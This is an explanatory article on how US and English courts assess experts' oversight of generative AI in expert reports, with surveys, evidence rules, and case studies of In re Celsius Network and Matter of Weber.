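# Adequate human oversight of generative AI in expert evidence, and how courts judge it

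## What courts require of an expert's opinion

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions because of their specialist knowledge. For example, a surgeon might give an opinion on whether an operation caused an injury, or an accountant on what a business was worth. Most experts set out their opinions in a written report before trial and may then have to answer questions on it under oath. Since about 2023, some have prepared these reports with generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot that produces new text or other content in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Their requests range from a spelling check to a finished report based on the case documents.

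A judge who receives an expert report prepared with generative AI must decide whether the opinion is still the expert's own, and whether the expert checked the tool's output well enough for a court to rely on it. Both depend on human oversight, which means that the expert directs the tool, checks and corrects its output, and decides whether to accept it. Courts in the United States and England have so far decided these cases mostly under rules that were not written with generative AI in mind.

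### How many experts use AI

Bond Solon, a British training company, surveys expert witnesses each autumn with the Law Society Gazette, a solicitors' magazine. The Gazette reported in 2023 that 8% of respondents had used AI in producing reports and 70% did not intend to. The share who had used it was 9.31% (50 of 537) in Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2024* (2024). Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025) found that 20% (106 of 525) had used AI in their expert work. Chance alone would almost never produce an increase that large between samples of this size, though the 2024 and 2025 respondents may have differed in other ways.

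The respondents volunteered, and they are a small part of the profession. *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reports an estimate of 31,000 expert witnesses in the UK, 7,500 of whom do the work regularly. Of the 2025 respondents, 71% worked in medicine or healthcare and 64% had more than ten years' practice as experts, so the figure may not hold for less experienced experts in other fields, such as software engineering.

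The 20% also covers very different uses. In comments to Bond Solon, experts described using AI for grammar checks, literature searches, summaries of long statements and calculations from data. One used ChatGPT as a "debating board" to challenge opinions already formed. Another typed bullet points while interviewing parents and had AI turn them into sentences, and a third tried and failed to turn a recorded consultation into a report. Several volunteered that they check every reference.

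Bond Solon also asked respondents about a situation one of its clients had faced, in which a solicitor insisted on supplying a draft expert report written by AI. Seventy-one of the 525 (14%) said they would accept this. Solicitor News' *High Court warns experts after solicitor insisted on using AI drafted report* reports that Mr Justice Waksman, a senior High Court judge, told the company's 2025 conference that a solicitor who insists on this commits a "gross breach of duty". Many experts seem unsure where the limits lie, as 89% wanted specific guidance. The answers date from September 2025, and use of AI has probably grown since. Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026) says Bond Solon scheduled its next survey for release on 6 November 2026.

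### Why an expert may give an opinion at all

An ordinary witness may testify only to what he or she perceived, and leaves the inferences to the judge or jury, but an expert may also give an opinion. *Evaluating the Expert Witness in the Modern Legal Landscape* (Keegan, 2024), a lecture by the Lady Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, traces the modern practice to *Folkes v Chadd* (1782), a dispute over whether an embankment had damaged a harbour in Norfolk. The trial judge refused to hear the engineer John Smeaton, who had not observed the harbour and could offer only opinion. On appeal, Lord Mansfield held that the jury should hear him, because nobody disputed the facts about the banks, tides and winds, and Smeaton understood the construction of harbours and the causes of their decay.

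An expert therefore earns this privilege through personal knowledge of the subject. Smeaton could take the facts from others, but he had to use his own understanding to draw a conclusion from them. Courts still look for that understanding in the individual witness. In *R v Brecani* (2021), as Keegan recounts, the English Court of Appeal refused to treat a government caseworker as an expert on modern slavery merely because the job involved deciding such cases. The judges were also wary of the caseworker's reliance on hearsay and on information that turned out to be inaccurate.

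Cross-examination, the questioning of a witness by the opposing side, is the main check on an expert's privilege of giving opinion evidence. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953), a Scottish case about blasting damage to houses, Lord President Cooper held that a scientist's bare assertion normally carries little weight, because nobody can test it by questions or appraise it independently. A later Scottish judge, Lord Prosser, said that "what carries weight is the reasoning, not the conclusion". An expert must therefore be able to explain why the report gives a particular figure, which records support it and which alternatives the expert ruled out. An expert who took a passage from an AI tool and never worked through it may be unable to do this, even if the passage is right.

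Independence is the other condition, and it is easily compromised because each side usually chooses and pays its own expert. Keegan notes that American trial lawyers used to call experts "saxophones" because the lawyer plays the tune. She describes a family case in Northern Ireland in which a doctor based in America picked out the parts of a mother's account that suited his diagnosis and discounted the rest. The court rejected his evidence. Generative AI makes this kind of selection easier. An expert can ask for the best case for one side as quickly as for a balanced assessment, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished text which one the expert requested.

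### Rule 702 and the American tests

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence decides whether a judge or jury may consider an expert's opinion at all, a question lawyers call admissibility. The current text, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), first requires that the witness qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the expert, known as the proponent, must then show that each of these is more likely than not:

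- (a) the expert's specialist knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The wording about the proponent's burden took effect on December 1, 2023. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* explains that it was meant to "clarify and emphasize" a burden that already existed. According to RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, one reason for the change was that some judges had been admitting weak opinions on the theory that a thin factual basis always affects only weight, meaning how much admitted evidence counts with the judge or jury.

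The side that calls an expert bears the burden of supporting the expert's opinion, so when the expert has used AI, the opponent need not prove that the output was wrong. If the expert cannot recall the prompt or say what material the tool drew on, that counts against the side that called the expert.

The proponent must show that the opinion is reliable, but does not have to prove it correct. The rulemaking committee's note on the 2000 amendment quotes an appeals court as saying that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible. An AI summary of a thousand pages of medical records could be such a step if the expert's conclusion depends on it and nobody compared it with the records. The same note also says that rejection of expert testimony is the exception, and that cross-examination remains the usual way to challenge evidence that is "shaky but admissible".

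Federal courts judge reliability using *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made trial judges the gatekeepers of expert evidence. The Court gave them a flexible list of factors to consider: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among specialists. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court extended the gatekeeping duty from scientists to all experts. New York's state courts still follow the older *Frye* test, from a 1923 appeals decision, which requires general acceptance in the relevant field.

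Some of this is hard to apply to generative AI because a chatbot has no single error rate; the rate depends on the task, the prompt and the version of the model. A model's published score on bar-exam questions would be of little help in estimating how often it misreads a scanned invoice. A standard that the committee took from *Kumho* may be more useful. Under it, experts should be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary professional work. An academic who checks every reference in a journal article therefore has no good excuse for not doing the same in a sworn declaration.

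Rule 702 applies alongside Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires parties to disclose the basis of an expert's opinions before trial. Lawyers now dispute whether this requirement covers AI prompts.

### The English duties

Rule 35.3 of the English Civil Procedure Rules places an expert's duty to help the court above any obligation to the client who pays. The rule is reproduced in ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35*, a summary from an accountants' association. Practice Direction 35, which the Ministry of Justice publishes to supplement the rules, calls for evidence that is the independent product of the expert. The phrase echoes *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981), in which the House of Lords wanted evidence free of litigation's influence "as to form or content", words that Radley-Gardner quotes in full in *The Rights and Wrongs of Expert Evidence*.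 The case concerned a lawsuit's influence on the witness, so it does not settle any question about software. Its reference to form is still relevant, because a tool that only polishes wording can change an opinion by turning "may have caused" into "caused".

Under the practice direction, an expert must list the literature and other material behind the report, separate facts within the expert's own knowledge from the rest, and summarise the range of opinion where specialists differ. The expert must also name whoever carried out any examination, measurement, test or experiment that the report uses, give that person's qualifications, and state whether the expert supervised any test or experiment. Interviews are not on the list, although psychologists and social workers often base reports on them. The drafters plainly assumed that a person did the work. Software has no qualifications to state,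 and the direction does not expressly require experts to record what an AI tool did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on procedure in England and Wales, has recommended a declaration to fill this gap.

Every report ends with a statement of truth. In it, the expert confirms that the opinions are their "true and complete professional opinions" and acknowledges that a false statement made without an honest belief in its truth may lead to proceedings for contempt of court. An expert who signs this statement without reading the AI-generated text in the report would be reckless at best.

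It is less clear how much AI drafting these duties allow. The law firm Kennedys argues in its note *AI* that the duties already oblige an expert to check anything a tool supplies, as with any other research source. In *Why AI creates unsteady foundations for expert witnesses* (Williams, 2025), Martin Burns of RICS, the surveyors' professional body, objects to an expert who has AI write the substance of a report (the facts, analysis, reasoning and opinions, as opposed to spelling and layout) and submits it without reviewing it to ensure it reflects an honest personal opinion. His objection does not settle whether an expert may have AI write the substance and then review it line by line. James McCreath, a barrister whom Williams also quotes, would let AI write a first draft of complicated factual material, provided the expert still checks the detail.

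### Repeating someone else's opinion

American courts had a rule against borrowed opinions long before generative AI. One expert may not simply "parrot" another, as the Drug and Device Law Blog, written by lawyers for drug and device manufacturers, puts it. If a witness only passes on a colleague's conclusion, the person who could defend the reasoning is not there to be cross-examined. Experts may still build on other people's work. A surgeon can rely on a radiologist's reading of a scan and a laboratory's blood results, so long as the surgeon's own judgment connects them to the opinion. The rule also covers text copied from other sources. In *Shoraka v. Bank of America* (2023), which did not involve AI, a federal court in California excluded a report made up almost entirely of paragraphs copied from websites.

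The bloggers see no reason to treat a chatbot differently. They think judges who concentrate on hallucinations, the plausible but false outputs that have embarrassed several experts, are focusing on the lesser problem. In their view, even an error-free report written by an AI tool would fail, because the opinion would not be the witness's. They cite the *Marriott* data-breach litigation (2022), where an expert had fed data into a set of algorithms and clicked "Go", and the court refused to accept a model whose reliability he had not tested. They conclude that AI-generated reports should stay out of evidence unless someone can validate how the algorithm works, which they understand to be impossible for most large language models.

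The argument about authorship is strong, but the conclusion probably claims too much. Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge, decides why it cracked, has AI draft the explanation and compares each sentence with the inspection notes. The reliability of that opinion depends on the notes and the engineer's reasoning, which counsel can probe without knowing anything about the model. If instead the tool calculated the load on the bridge and nobody repeated the calculation, the output is the evidence, and the demand for validation seems right. The Drug and Device Law Blog itself accepts that a court could, without contradiction, admit an expert who consulted ChatGPT only after finishing the report.

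### How a language model produces text

The comparison with a human colleague also fails when a lawyer would want to ask the colleague for an explanation. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Copilot, works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the reference manual on scientific evidence for American judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) describe AI learning as generally statistical and caution that it is not learning in the human sense.

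To answer a prompt, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, selects one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The usual conversion is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the program draws at random according to those odds, two runs of the same prompt will pick the same token only 51% of the time. Each choice becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so one early difference can lead to a different answer. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first token's share to 87% and makes repetition likelier. Even at the lowest setting, an answer can change when the supplier updates the model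 or when a built-in web search returns other pages. A New York judge who tried a simple financial calculation in Copilot got three different results, as the Drug and Device Law Blog recounts.

Invented sources come from the same process. References follow a rigid pattern of surnames, title, journal and year, and a model that has processed many of them can assemble a new one that looks perfect. It chooses one token after another without checking whether the article exists. Many current tools also search the web or a database, which helps, but the model can still garble the details of a real source. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), a person found a real article through Google and used the AI model Claude to format the citation. Claude returned a fictitious title and the wrong authors.

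Dame Victoria Sharp, then president of the King's Bench Division of the English High Court, warned in June 2025 that a chatbot's coherent and plausible answers "may turn out to be entirely incorrect". Kennedys quotes the passage and argues that it applies to experts as much as to the lawyers she was addressing. She was discussing freely available tools of that time, and models have improved a great deal since, but her remedy of checking results against authoritative sources does not depend on their error rate. Verification means comparing an output with a source independent of the tool that produced it. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not qualify, because the reply is one more output. A lawyer also cannot cross-examine the model about how it reached a figure, because its explanation is newly generated text and may not match the computation that produced the figure. A court can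 examine the saved prompt, the output, the underlying documents and the expert's account of the checking, so Kennedys advises solicitors to have experts document the process and keep their prompts.

### What a court can do about poor oversight

Exclusion is the most severe action a court can take against the evidence itself. The judge refuses to consider the opinion, and a party that needed it to prove negligence or damages may lose the case. Courts excluded AI-assisted expert evidence in *In re Celsius Network* (2023), *Matter of Weber* (2024) and *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), all of which the Drug and Device Law Blog discusses. Correcting errors quickly may not help. In *Kohls*, the court refused to let the state file an amended declaration that removed the false citations.

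If an error affects only one passage, a judge can strike that passage and keep the rest. The *Concord* court struck only the paragraph that relied on the garbled citation, but it said the mistake undermined the credibility of the expert's whole declaration.

A judge may also admit the report but give it little weight. This suits English civil and family cases, where a judge usually decides the facts without a jury and so has no jurors to shield from unreliable evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two examples from 2026. In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, the Family Court could not place significant weight on a social worker's evidence, partly because AI had generated an entire report from her notes. In *Abbott v MOD*, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence that relied on an AI-based tool, because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results. In an American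 jury trial, the jurors weigh the evidence themselves after hearing the cross-examination.

A court can make a costs order requiring the party responsible, or sometimes its lawyers, to pay what the other side spent on tracing false references or answering a report that should never have been served. It can combine this order with any of the other responses, or use it alone where the error wasted time but did not affect the opinion.

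A court can compel disclosure earlier, before anyone knows how good the oversight was. A federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered one side in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* to hand over its expert's AI prompts, reasoning that an expert's methodology is open to inquiry before trial. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), the order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

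## A report written by AI in 72 hours: In re Celsius Network

In November 2023, Martin Glenn, the chief bankruptcy judge for the Southern District of New York, excluded a 172-page expert report that AI had written within 72 hours. In his opinion in *In re Celsius Network* (2023), he did not name the AI tool, but he quoted at length from the answers of the expert, Hussein Faraj, about what he had done himself and what he had left to others. Glenn also let Faraj testify in person, so the case allows an unusually direct comparison between an AI-written report and the opinions its expert could defend.

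### What was the token worth?

Celsius Network was a cryptocurrency lender with its own token, CEL. Customers who held CEL got cheaper loans and higher rewards on their deposits. On June 12, 2022, Celsius stopped all trading on its platform, which trapped about 95% of the tokens in circulation. The other 5% continued to trade elsewhere, and their price rose from $0.28 to $0.81 by July 13, when Celsius filed for bankruptcy.

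Creditors were entitled to a share of what the company's estate was worth on the filing date, so the court needed a value for CEL on that day. Celsius and the official creditors' committee thought the token was probably worth nothing and offered $0.25 as a compromise. Otis Davis, a creditor who represented himself, wanted $0.81 or more, which would have at least tripled each holder's claim. He called Faraj as his valuation expert. CEL was hard to value because the only market price came from the small share of tokens still trading on other platforms, and customers could no longer get any of the token's benefits on Celsius's own platform.

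### What Faraj did

Judge Glenn accepted that Faraj "directed and guided" the report. Faraj testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive one, and elsewhere he described it as a six-to-eight-week job. Those estimates are consistent if three or four people work full time. Faraj had a team, but he did not know what, if anything, its members had done to review and summarise the sources. He had not himself reviewed the underlying material for any of the cited sources.

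Faster drafting alone cannot explain the saving of more than 900 hours. Even at two hours a page, drafting 172 pages would take 344 hours, leaving more than 650 for research, calculation and checking. Faraj agreed that 72 hours was not enough for a comprehensive report.

Faraj did read the report, and Judge Glenn remarked that reading it took him longer than generating it. The remark is weak evidence of poor oversight, although the Drug and Device Law Blog quotes it as part of the case against the report. AI tools write faster than people read, so a careful reviewer should expect to spend longer on a draft than the tool did. It matters more whether the reviewer checks the draft against the sources, and Faraj had not looked at them.

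### The grounds of exclusion

Judge Glenn applied the older wording of Rule 702, three weeks before the amendment on the proponent's burden took effect. He first addressed the report's lack of sufficient facts or data. The report contained almost no citations for most of its methods, facts and opinions, and it cited no information about CEL itself. It recommended considering features that CEL never had, such as governance rights, which let the holders of some tokens vote on how a platform operates. Someone valuing CEL should have noticed that these rights did not apply, though a general passage about crypto tokens might reasonably mention them.

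He also found that no standards controlled the operation of the AI. He did not say what standards would have satisfied him, and turned next to the report's errors. A 92-word paragraph appeared twice, and the report gave the wrong dates for the trading window that Faraj had chosen to evaluate. The repetition could not have changed the valuation, but it suggests that nobody edited the text very carefully. The wrong dates were potentially serious because the price of CEL had almost tripled in a month. Faraj conceded that nobody could prepare such a report in 72 hours without introducing errors.

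The last ground was Faraj's method, a "fair value" approach that he had developed himself. It was not widely accepted for valuing cryptocurrency, his peers had not tested it, and no investment bank publicly reported a fair value for any token tied to a single platform. The report cited no academic work to support it. This objection would have been just as strong if Faraj had written the report without AI.

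A similar complaint about missing standards arose earlier, in the 2022 *Marriott* litigation, where the expert clicked "Go" on a set of untested algorithms. In a passage quoted by the Drug and Device Law Blog, the Maryland federal court said such a result can fail because someone programmed the algorithm badly, because its analytical steps are wrong or incomplete, or because nobody tested whether the process produces accurate results. The court called that testing "a condition precedent" to admissibility, and the expert's confidence that his model suited the facts could not replace it.

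An expert could test a valuation algorithm by running it on assets with known prices and measuring the error. A long AI-written report is harder to test this way because it mixes facts, calculations and judgments, and a good result on one report does not guarantee that the next will be accurate. But an expert can check the report itself by opening each source, repeating each calculation and comparing each date with the trading records. Faraj neither tested the tool nor checked the report in this way.

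### Authorship or reliability?

In *Celsius*, Judge Glenn excluded the report as unreliable under Rule 702 because of its data, errors and method. The Drug and Device Law Blog reads the decision as excluding the report because AI wrote it, which seems to overstate the holding. Judge Glenn did begin with authorship. He wrote that a proper expert report reflects the expert's own knowledge and methods and "embodies their testimony", and he found that Faraj had not written this one. But he concluded from this that he should evaluate the report and the witness separately. He would probably also have excluded a human-written report with the same unread sources and homemade method.

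The sources Faraj did not read also bear on authorship. Because he had not read them, his report lacked an adequate factual basis, and he had adopted an interpretation of the evidence from the tool or his team without forming his own.

Could he have saved the report by reading it more carefully? The defects differ a good deal in this respect:

| Defect | What careful reading could achieve | What else the report needed |
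|---|---|---|
| Duplicated paragraph | Find it | Nothing beyond deletion |
| Wrong trading dates | Find them, if the reader had the trading records open | New calculations wherever the dates mattered |
| Governance rights that CEL never had | Find the mistake, if the reader knew the token | Sourced facts about CEL |
| Unread sources and missing citations | Show where support was missing | Someone to read the sources and cite evidence for each claim |
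| Untested personal method | Nothing | An accepted method, or proper tests of this one |

Faraj had read the report, but even the errors that were easiest to spot remained. Reading it was also not enough to make the opinion his, because an expert may find a fluent argument convincing without considering whether the evidence supports it. If Faraj had worked through the sources and independently reached the same conclusions, the case for calling the opinion his own would have been much stronger, even if software had written the sentences.

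### Why Faraj could still testify

Judge Glenn admitted Faraj's live testimony. Faraj had no formal degrees, but he had spent years preparing research and development documents about cryptocurrencies, and he spoke knowledgeably about them. There was also no jury that the testimony might confuse, and a judge sitting alone can hear an expert first and disregard the evidence later. The lawyers for Celsius and the committee had questioned Faraj under oath before the hearing, and many of the creditors without lawyers questioned him during it.

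His answers did not help Davis, because he agreed with Maxwell Galka, the expert for Celsius and the committee, that the market for CEL was dislocated and that the token's value had fallen between the freeze and the bankruptcy filing. He also agreed that by then CEL had no intrinsic value, only speculative value, which he had not quantified. Judge Glenn relied on both experts when he found that $0.25 was a reasonable, even generous, settlement.

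The judge excluded Davis's expert report, and his own expert's testimony then supported the other side. These concessions were the opinions that Faraj himself was prepared to defend under questioning, and the judge found them more useful than 172 pages of generated text. In a jury trial, the judge would have had to decide whether to let Faraj testify before the jurors heard him, and might well have been less willing to exclude the report but still admit his testimony.

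### "Prepared and signed by the witness"

Rule 26 deals more directly with authorship, although Judge Glenn did not rest his decision on it. Under Rule 26(a)(2)(B), a party that calls an expert must generally disclose a written report "prepared and signed by the witness". Zuckerman Spaeder's *New Question for Expert Witness* (2025), a law firm's commentary, quotes the rulemaking committee's 1993 note on these words. The note allows lawyers to help prepare the report, and gives car mechanics as an example of experts who may need that help. The report must still reflect the testimony the witness will give.

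Courts generally decide whether an expert had too much help by asking whether the expert substantially participated in preparing the report. *Manning v. Crockett*, a decades-old decision from a federal court in Illinois, has been influential. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) quotes the court's objection to lawyers who write an opinion "from whole cloth" and then ask the expert to adopt it. The judge held that preparing a report implies "involvement other than perusing a report drafted by someone else" and signing it.

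The test does not require experts to write their reports themselves. In *McCoy v. GEICO Indemnity Co.*, a recent case that Scarinci Hollenbeck also discusses, a federal court in New Jersey accepted that a lawyer may put an expert's views into writing if the report genuinely reflects them. Akin Gump's *Attorneys Can Assist in Drafting Expert Reports, But Experts Must Substantially Participate* (2017) describes a patent dispute in which Tech Pharmacy complained that the other side's expert had parroted a legal motion and another expert's report. That court also allowed lawyers to assist as long as the substance of the opinions came from the expert.

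Zuckerman Spaeder cites *Bekaert v. City of Dyersburg* (2009) and *Government Employees Insurance v. Right Spinal Clinic* (2022) as cases where courts excluded experts who failed the test. In *Numatics v. Balluff* (2014), the judge criticised reports drafted by counsel and barred the expert's testimony partly for that reason. But according to the firm, courts strike relatively few opinions outright for ghostwriting. Most let the opposing lawyer question the expert about who wrote the report, and leave the judge or jury to decide how much weight to give the opinion.

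Courts have also considered work by assistants and consultants, usually when the other side asks to see it. Rule 26 protects drafts of an expert's report from disclosure. In *Deangelis v. Corzine*, as Scarinci Hollenbeck explains, the protection covered a consultant's write-up and chart because the consultant produced them for the report, which included them with revisions. Other courts have protected rough analyses by an expert's assistants. These courts treated help from other people as a normal part of preparing a report, but their rulings do not establish that an expert may delegate the analysis and sign the result without checking it.

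### Does the comparison with a ghostwriter hold for AI?

One can reasonably argue that an expert has "prepared" a report that AI drafted. Zuckerman Spaeder suggests that writing the prompts and reviewing the outputs could count as preparing it. Scarinci Hollenbeck reasons that if a lawyer may write up an expert's views, a report that AI drafts from the expert's own analysis should also be able to qualify as a draft. National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* reports that a federal court in Nevada accepted in September 2026 that text from ChatGPT could be a protected draft.

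The declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* is an example of such drafting. According to Zuckerman Spaeder's summary of the expert's own account, he researched the topic, wrote down his points and had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn them into paragraphs. That is quite close to a mechanic explaining the brake failure to a lawyer who writes it up. The court still excluded the declaration over its false citations, so even an expert who participates substantially can lose the whole declaration by failing to verify it.

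Zuckerman Spaeder also gives the opposing argument, that AI drafting may be worse than drafting by lawyers because the tool's reasoning is opaque and sometimes fanciful. It may matter more that lawyers usually lack the expert's specialist knowledge. If a lawyer types a detailed analysis of metal fatigue, it almost certainly came from the engineer or another identifiable specialist. An AI tool can write the same analysis from a one-line prompt. The technical quality of an AI-drafted report is therefore much weaker evidence that the expert contributed anything, so a court needs to look at the expert's notes, the instructions to the tool and the changes to its drafts.

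For this reason, prompting and reviewing should not be enough by themselves. Faraj could claim to have done both, since he directed the tool, supplied his own valuation method and read the whole report. A better test, from Scarinci Hollenbeck, is whether AI only wrote down an opinion the expert had already developed or supplied "the facts, analysis, or conclusion" that the expert later adopted. Faraj would probably fail this test because, although the method was his, he could not vouch for the facts.

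Some experts will fall in between. A surgeon might decide from long experience that an operation caused an injury, then ask a chatbot to write the reasons. Only the conclusion would be the surgeon's own, and courts give most weight to the reasons. The surgeon could still adopt the reasons properly by checking each one against the patient's records and the medical literature, and rejecting any that played no part in the decision.

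AI drafting may have the advantage of being easier to trace than help from lawyers. Rule 26 protects most communications between experts and lawyers, so an opponent often cannot find out who suggested a sentence. A saved chatbot conversation may show exactly who contributed what, although courts disagree about whether the other side can see it.

The participation test cannot be applied without an expert. In *Shirran*, a 2026 British Columbia tribunal case, the owners of a flat blamed their neighbours' vegetable plants for an infestation of bugs and spiders, and submitted several AI-generated opinions. Mondaq's *Expert Reports Generated By Artificial Intelligence Are Prone To Being Ignored* reports that the tribunal gave the opinions no weight, because expert evidence must come from "a known individual with known qualifications" and specific knowledge of the issue. The tribunal could reject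 them for that reason without deciding whether the plants had caused the infestation.

### Em dashes in Taction v. Apple

Faraj admitted that AI had written his report. Without such an admission, an opponent who suspects AI use has to find other evidence, and in *Taction Technology v. Apple* (2026) Apple tried to prove it from punctuation. Taction, a headphone maker, had sued Apple in a California federal court over two vibration patents. The jury awarded Taction $5.7 billion, the largest patent verdict in American history according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Historic $5.7B Patent Verdict*. Apple has appealed (AppleInsider, *Apple has appealed the $5.7B Taction verdict*, 2026).

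Apple argued that an expert's increased use of em dashes in her corrected report showed she had generated it with AI. The court called this evidence "unimpressive" and "unpersuasive", according to Scarinci Hollenbeck.

The court was right to be sceptical. Chatbots have often used a lot of em dashes, but so do many human writers and editors, and word processors can insert them automatically when someone types two hyphens. Someone else may also have edited a corrected report. Suppose that 20% of experts use AI, the share in Bond Solon's 2025 survey of British experts. Suppose also, for illustration, that em dashes increase in 60% of the reports that experts revise with AI and in 30% of the others. Out of 100 experts, 12 who used AI and 24 who did not would have more em dashes in their revised reports. A judge who inferred AI use from the increase would be wrong in two thirds of those cases.

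Opponents may soon have better evidence of AI use. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to make their output detectable as artificial, with some exceptions. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that Google already watermarks text from its Gemini app and that Anthropic has announced watermarks for future Claude models. Software can use such a watermark to estimate the probability that a particular model produced a passage. Even a very high probability would not establish whether the expert asked the model to polish finished paragraphs or to produce the whole analysis.

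According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, the *Taction* court also required the expert's "substantial participation" in writing the report for it to count as a protected draft, the same standard that earlier courts had applied to help from lawyers. The firm does not describe what she contributed, so the case is more useful on how to prove AI use than on how much participation is enough.

The questioning of Faraj is a better model for an opposing lawyer than Apple's argument about dashes. The lawyers asked him whether the report contained errors, who had developed the method and whether 72 hours had been enough, and they established that he had not reviewed the sources. An expert who had written the report without AI would need good answers to the same questions.

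## Calculations the expert could not explain: Matter of Weber

Hussein Faraj had AI write an entire report, but Judge Jonathan Schopf considered a much smaller use in *Matter of Weber* (2024). Charles Ranson, an expert on trusts, had used Microsoft Copilot while working on a one-page estimate of investment losses. The arithmetic was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, yet Ranson could not tell the court what he had asked Copilot or where its answer came from.

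### The Cat Island property

Michael Weber died in 2003 and left much of his estate in trust for his son, Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust included a holiday property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. Susan kept it, partly for sentimental reasons, and sold it in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen filed an objection in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, which handles wills and trusts. He argued that she should have sold the property much earlier and invested the money.

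Ranson was Owen's expert. Midway through the hearing, he produced a damages report that assumed a sale in 2004 for a net $250,000 and estimated what that sum would have earned in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund.

Schopf found that Owen had not proved any breach of duty, so he did not need a damages figure, but he criticised Ranson's anyway. The trust did not own the property until January 2008, more than three years after Ranson's start date. Ranson had left out the $485,000 from the actual sale, and apparently fund fees and taxes too. He admitted that the industry's standard method meant going through about 216 investment statements, and said he had not done this because it cost too much. He also did not know the difference between lost capital and lost profit, the two measures of damages the parties were arguing about.

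### Did Copilot make the figures or check them?

Commentators disagree about how Ranson used Copilot. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, writes that Ranson used it to compute the value of the investment, and the Drug and Device Law Blog also attributes the figures to Copilot. In *How not to use AI in expert evidence*, a case note for Britain's Expert Witness Institute, Mosby (2024) writes that Ranson used it to cross-check the figures.

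The opinion supports Mosby's reading. Schopf wrote that Ranson relied on Copilot "in cross-checking his calculations". He later refused to accept "calculations which are performed by artificial intelligence", which may explain the other reading. He did not say how Ranson had done the original calculation or what answer Copilot had given.

If Copilot only checked the figure, Ranson could still have defended it by showing his own work. The check added no support for the figure, because he could not recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it reached an answer. Nobody could tell whether Copilot had tested his figure or just repeated his assumptions. If he had typed in the 2004 start date, for example, a matching answer would have confirmed only the arithmetic.

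Ranson insisted that experts in fiduciary services, the management of property for other people, generally accept Copilot and similar tools for drafting reports. General acceptance matters under New York's *Frye* test, but he could not name a publication or any other source to support his claim. Even if he was right about drafting, that would not show that his profession accepts a chatbot as a check on investment returns.

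Schopf admitted both of Ranson's reports over the trustee's objection, although the Drug and Device Law Blog describes Ranson's damages opinions as excluded. Schopf then declined to credit the reports, so *Weber* is a case about weight rather than admissibility.

### Three computers, three answers

Schopf himself asked Copilot, on a court computer, for the value of $250,000 invested in the Vanguard fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021, and got $949,070.97. Two other court computers returned $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He accepted that the differences were small but thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

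The answers differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%. The usual formula for compound growth is

final value = starting value × (1 + r)^t

where r is the annual return and t is the number of years, here about 16.08. With a return of 8.65%, $250,000 grows to about $949,300. Changing the return by a hundredth of a percentage point changes the result by about $1,400, so Copilot's three answers correspond to returns of between 8.64% and 8.66%.

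Ranson's start date mattered far more. At the same steady 8.65%, money invested in January 2008 would have grown to about $736,000 by January 2021, about $213,000 less. This is only an illustration, because the fund's actual returns were not steady, but the difference is about 75 times the variation that worried Schopf.

Schopf's test also could not establish which answer, if any, was right. All three could have come from a similar but mistaken estimate of the fund's return, and Schopf did not report comparing them with its published performance. He noted that the first answer differed from Ranson's figure, but this proves little because nobody knew what Ranson had asked. Schopf's own prompt did not specify whether to reinvest dividends or deduct taxes.

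### Why a spreadsheet repeats its answer

A spreadsheet applies a stored formula to stored numbers, so it gives the same answer each time, and the opposing lawyer can click on the cell to see which return the expert used. A language model answering in ordinary text samples the digits of a number token by token, so they can vary from run to run just as its wording does. Schopf did not record whether Copilot also searched the web. If it did, it may have found a different return each time.

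Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always pick the most likely token, which reduces the variation but often does not remove it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of repeated runs at temperature zero gave distinct outputs with GPT-4o mini, and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Many such differences may be only in wording, which would not affect a damages figure.

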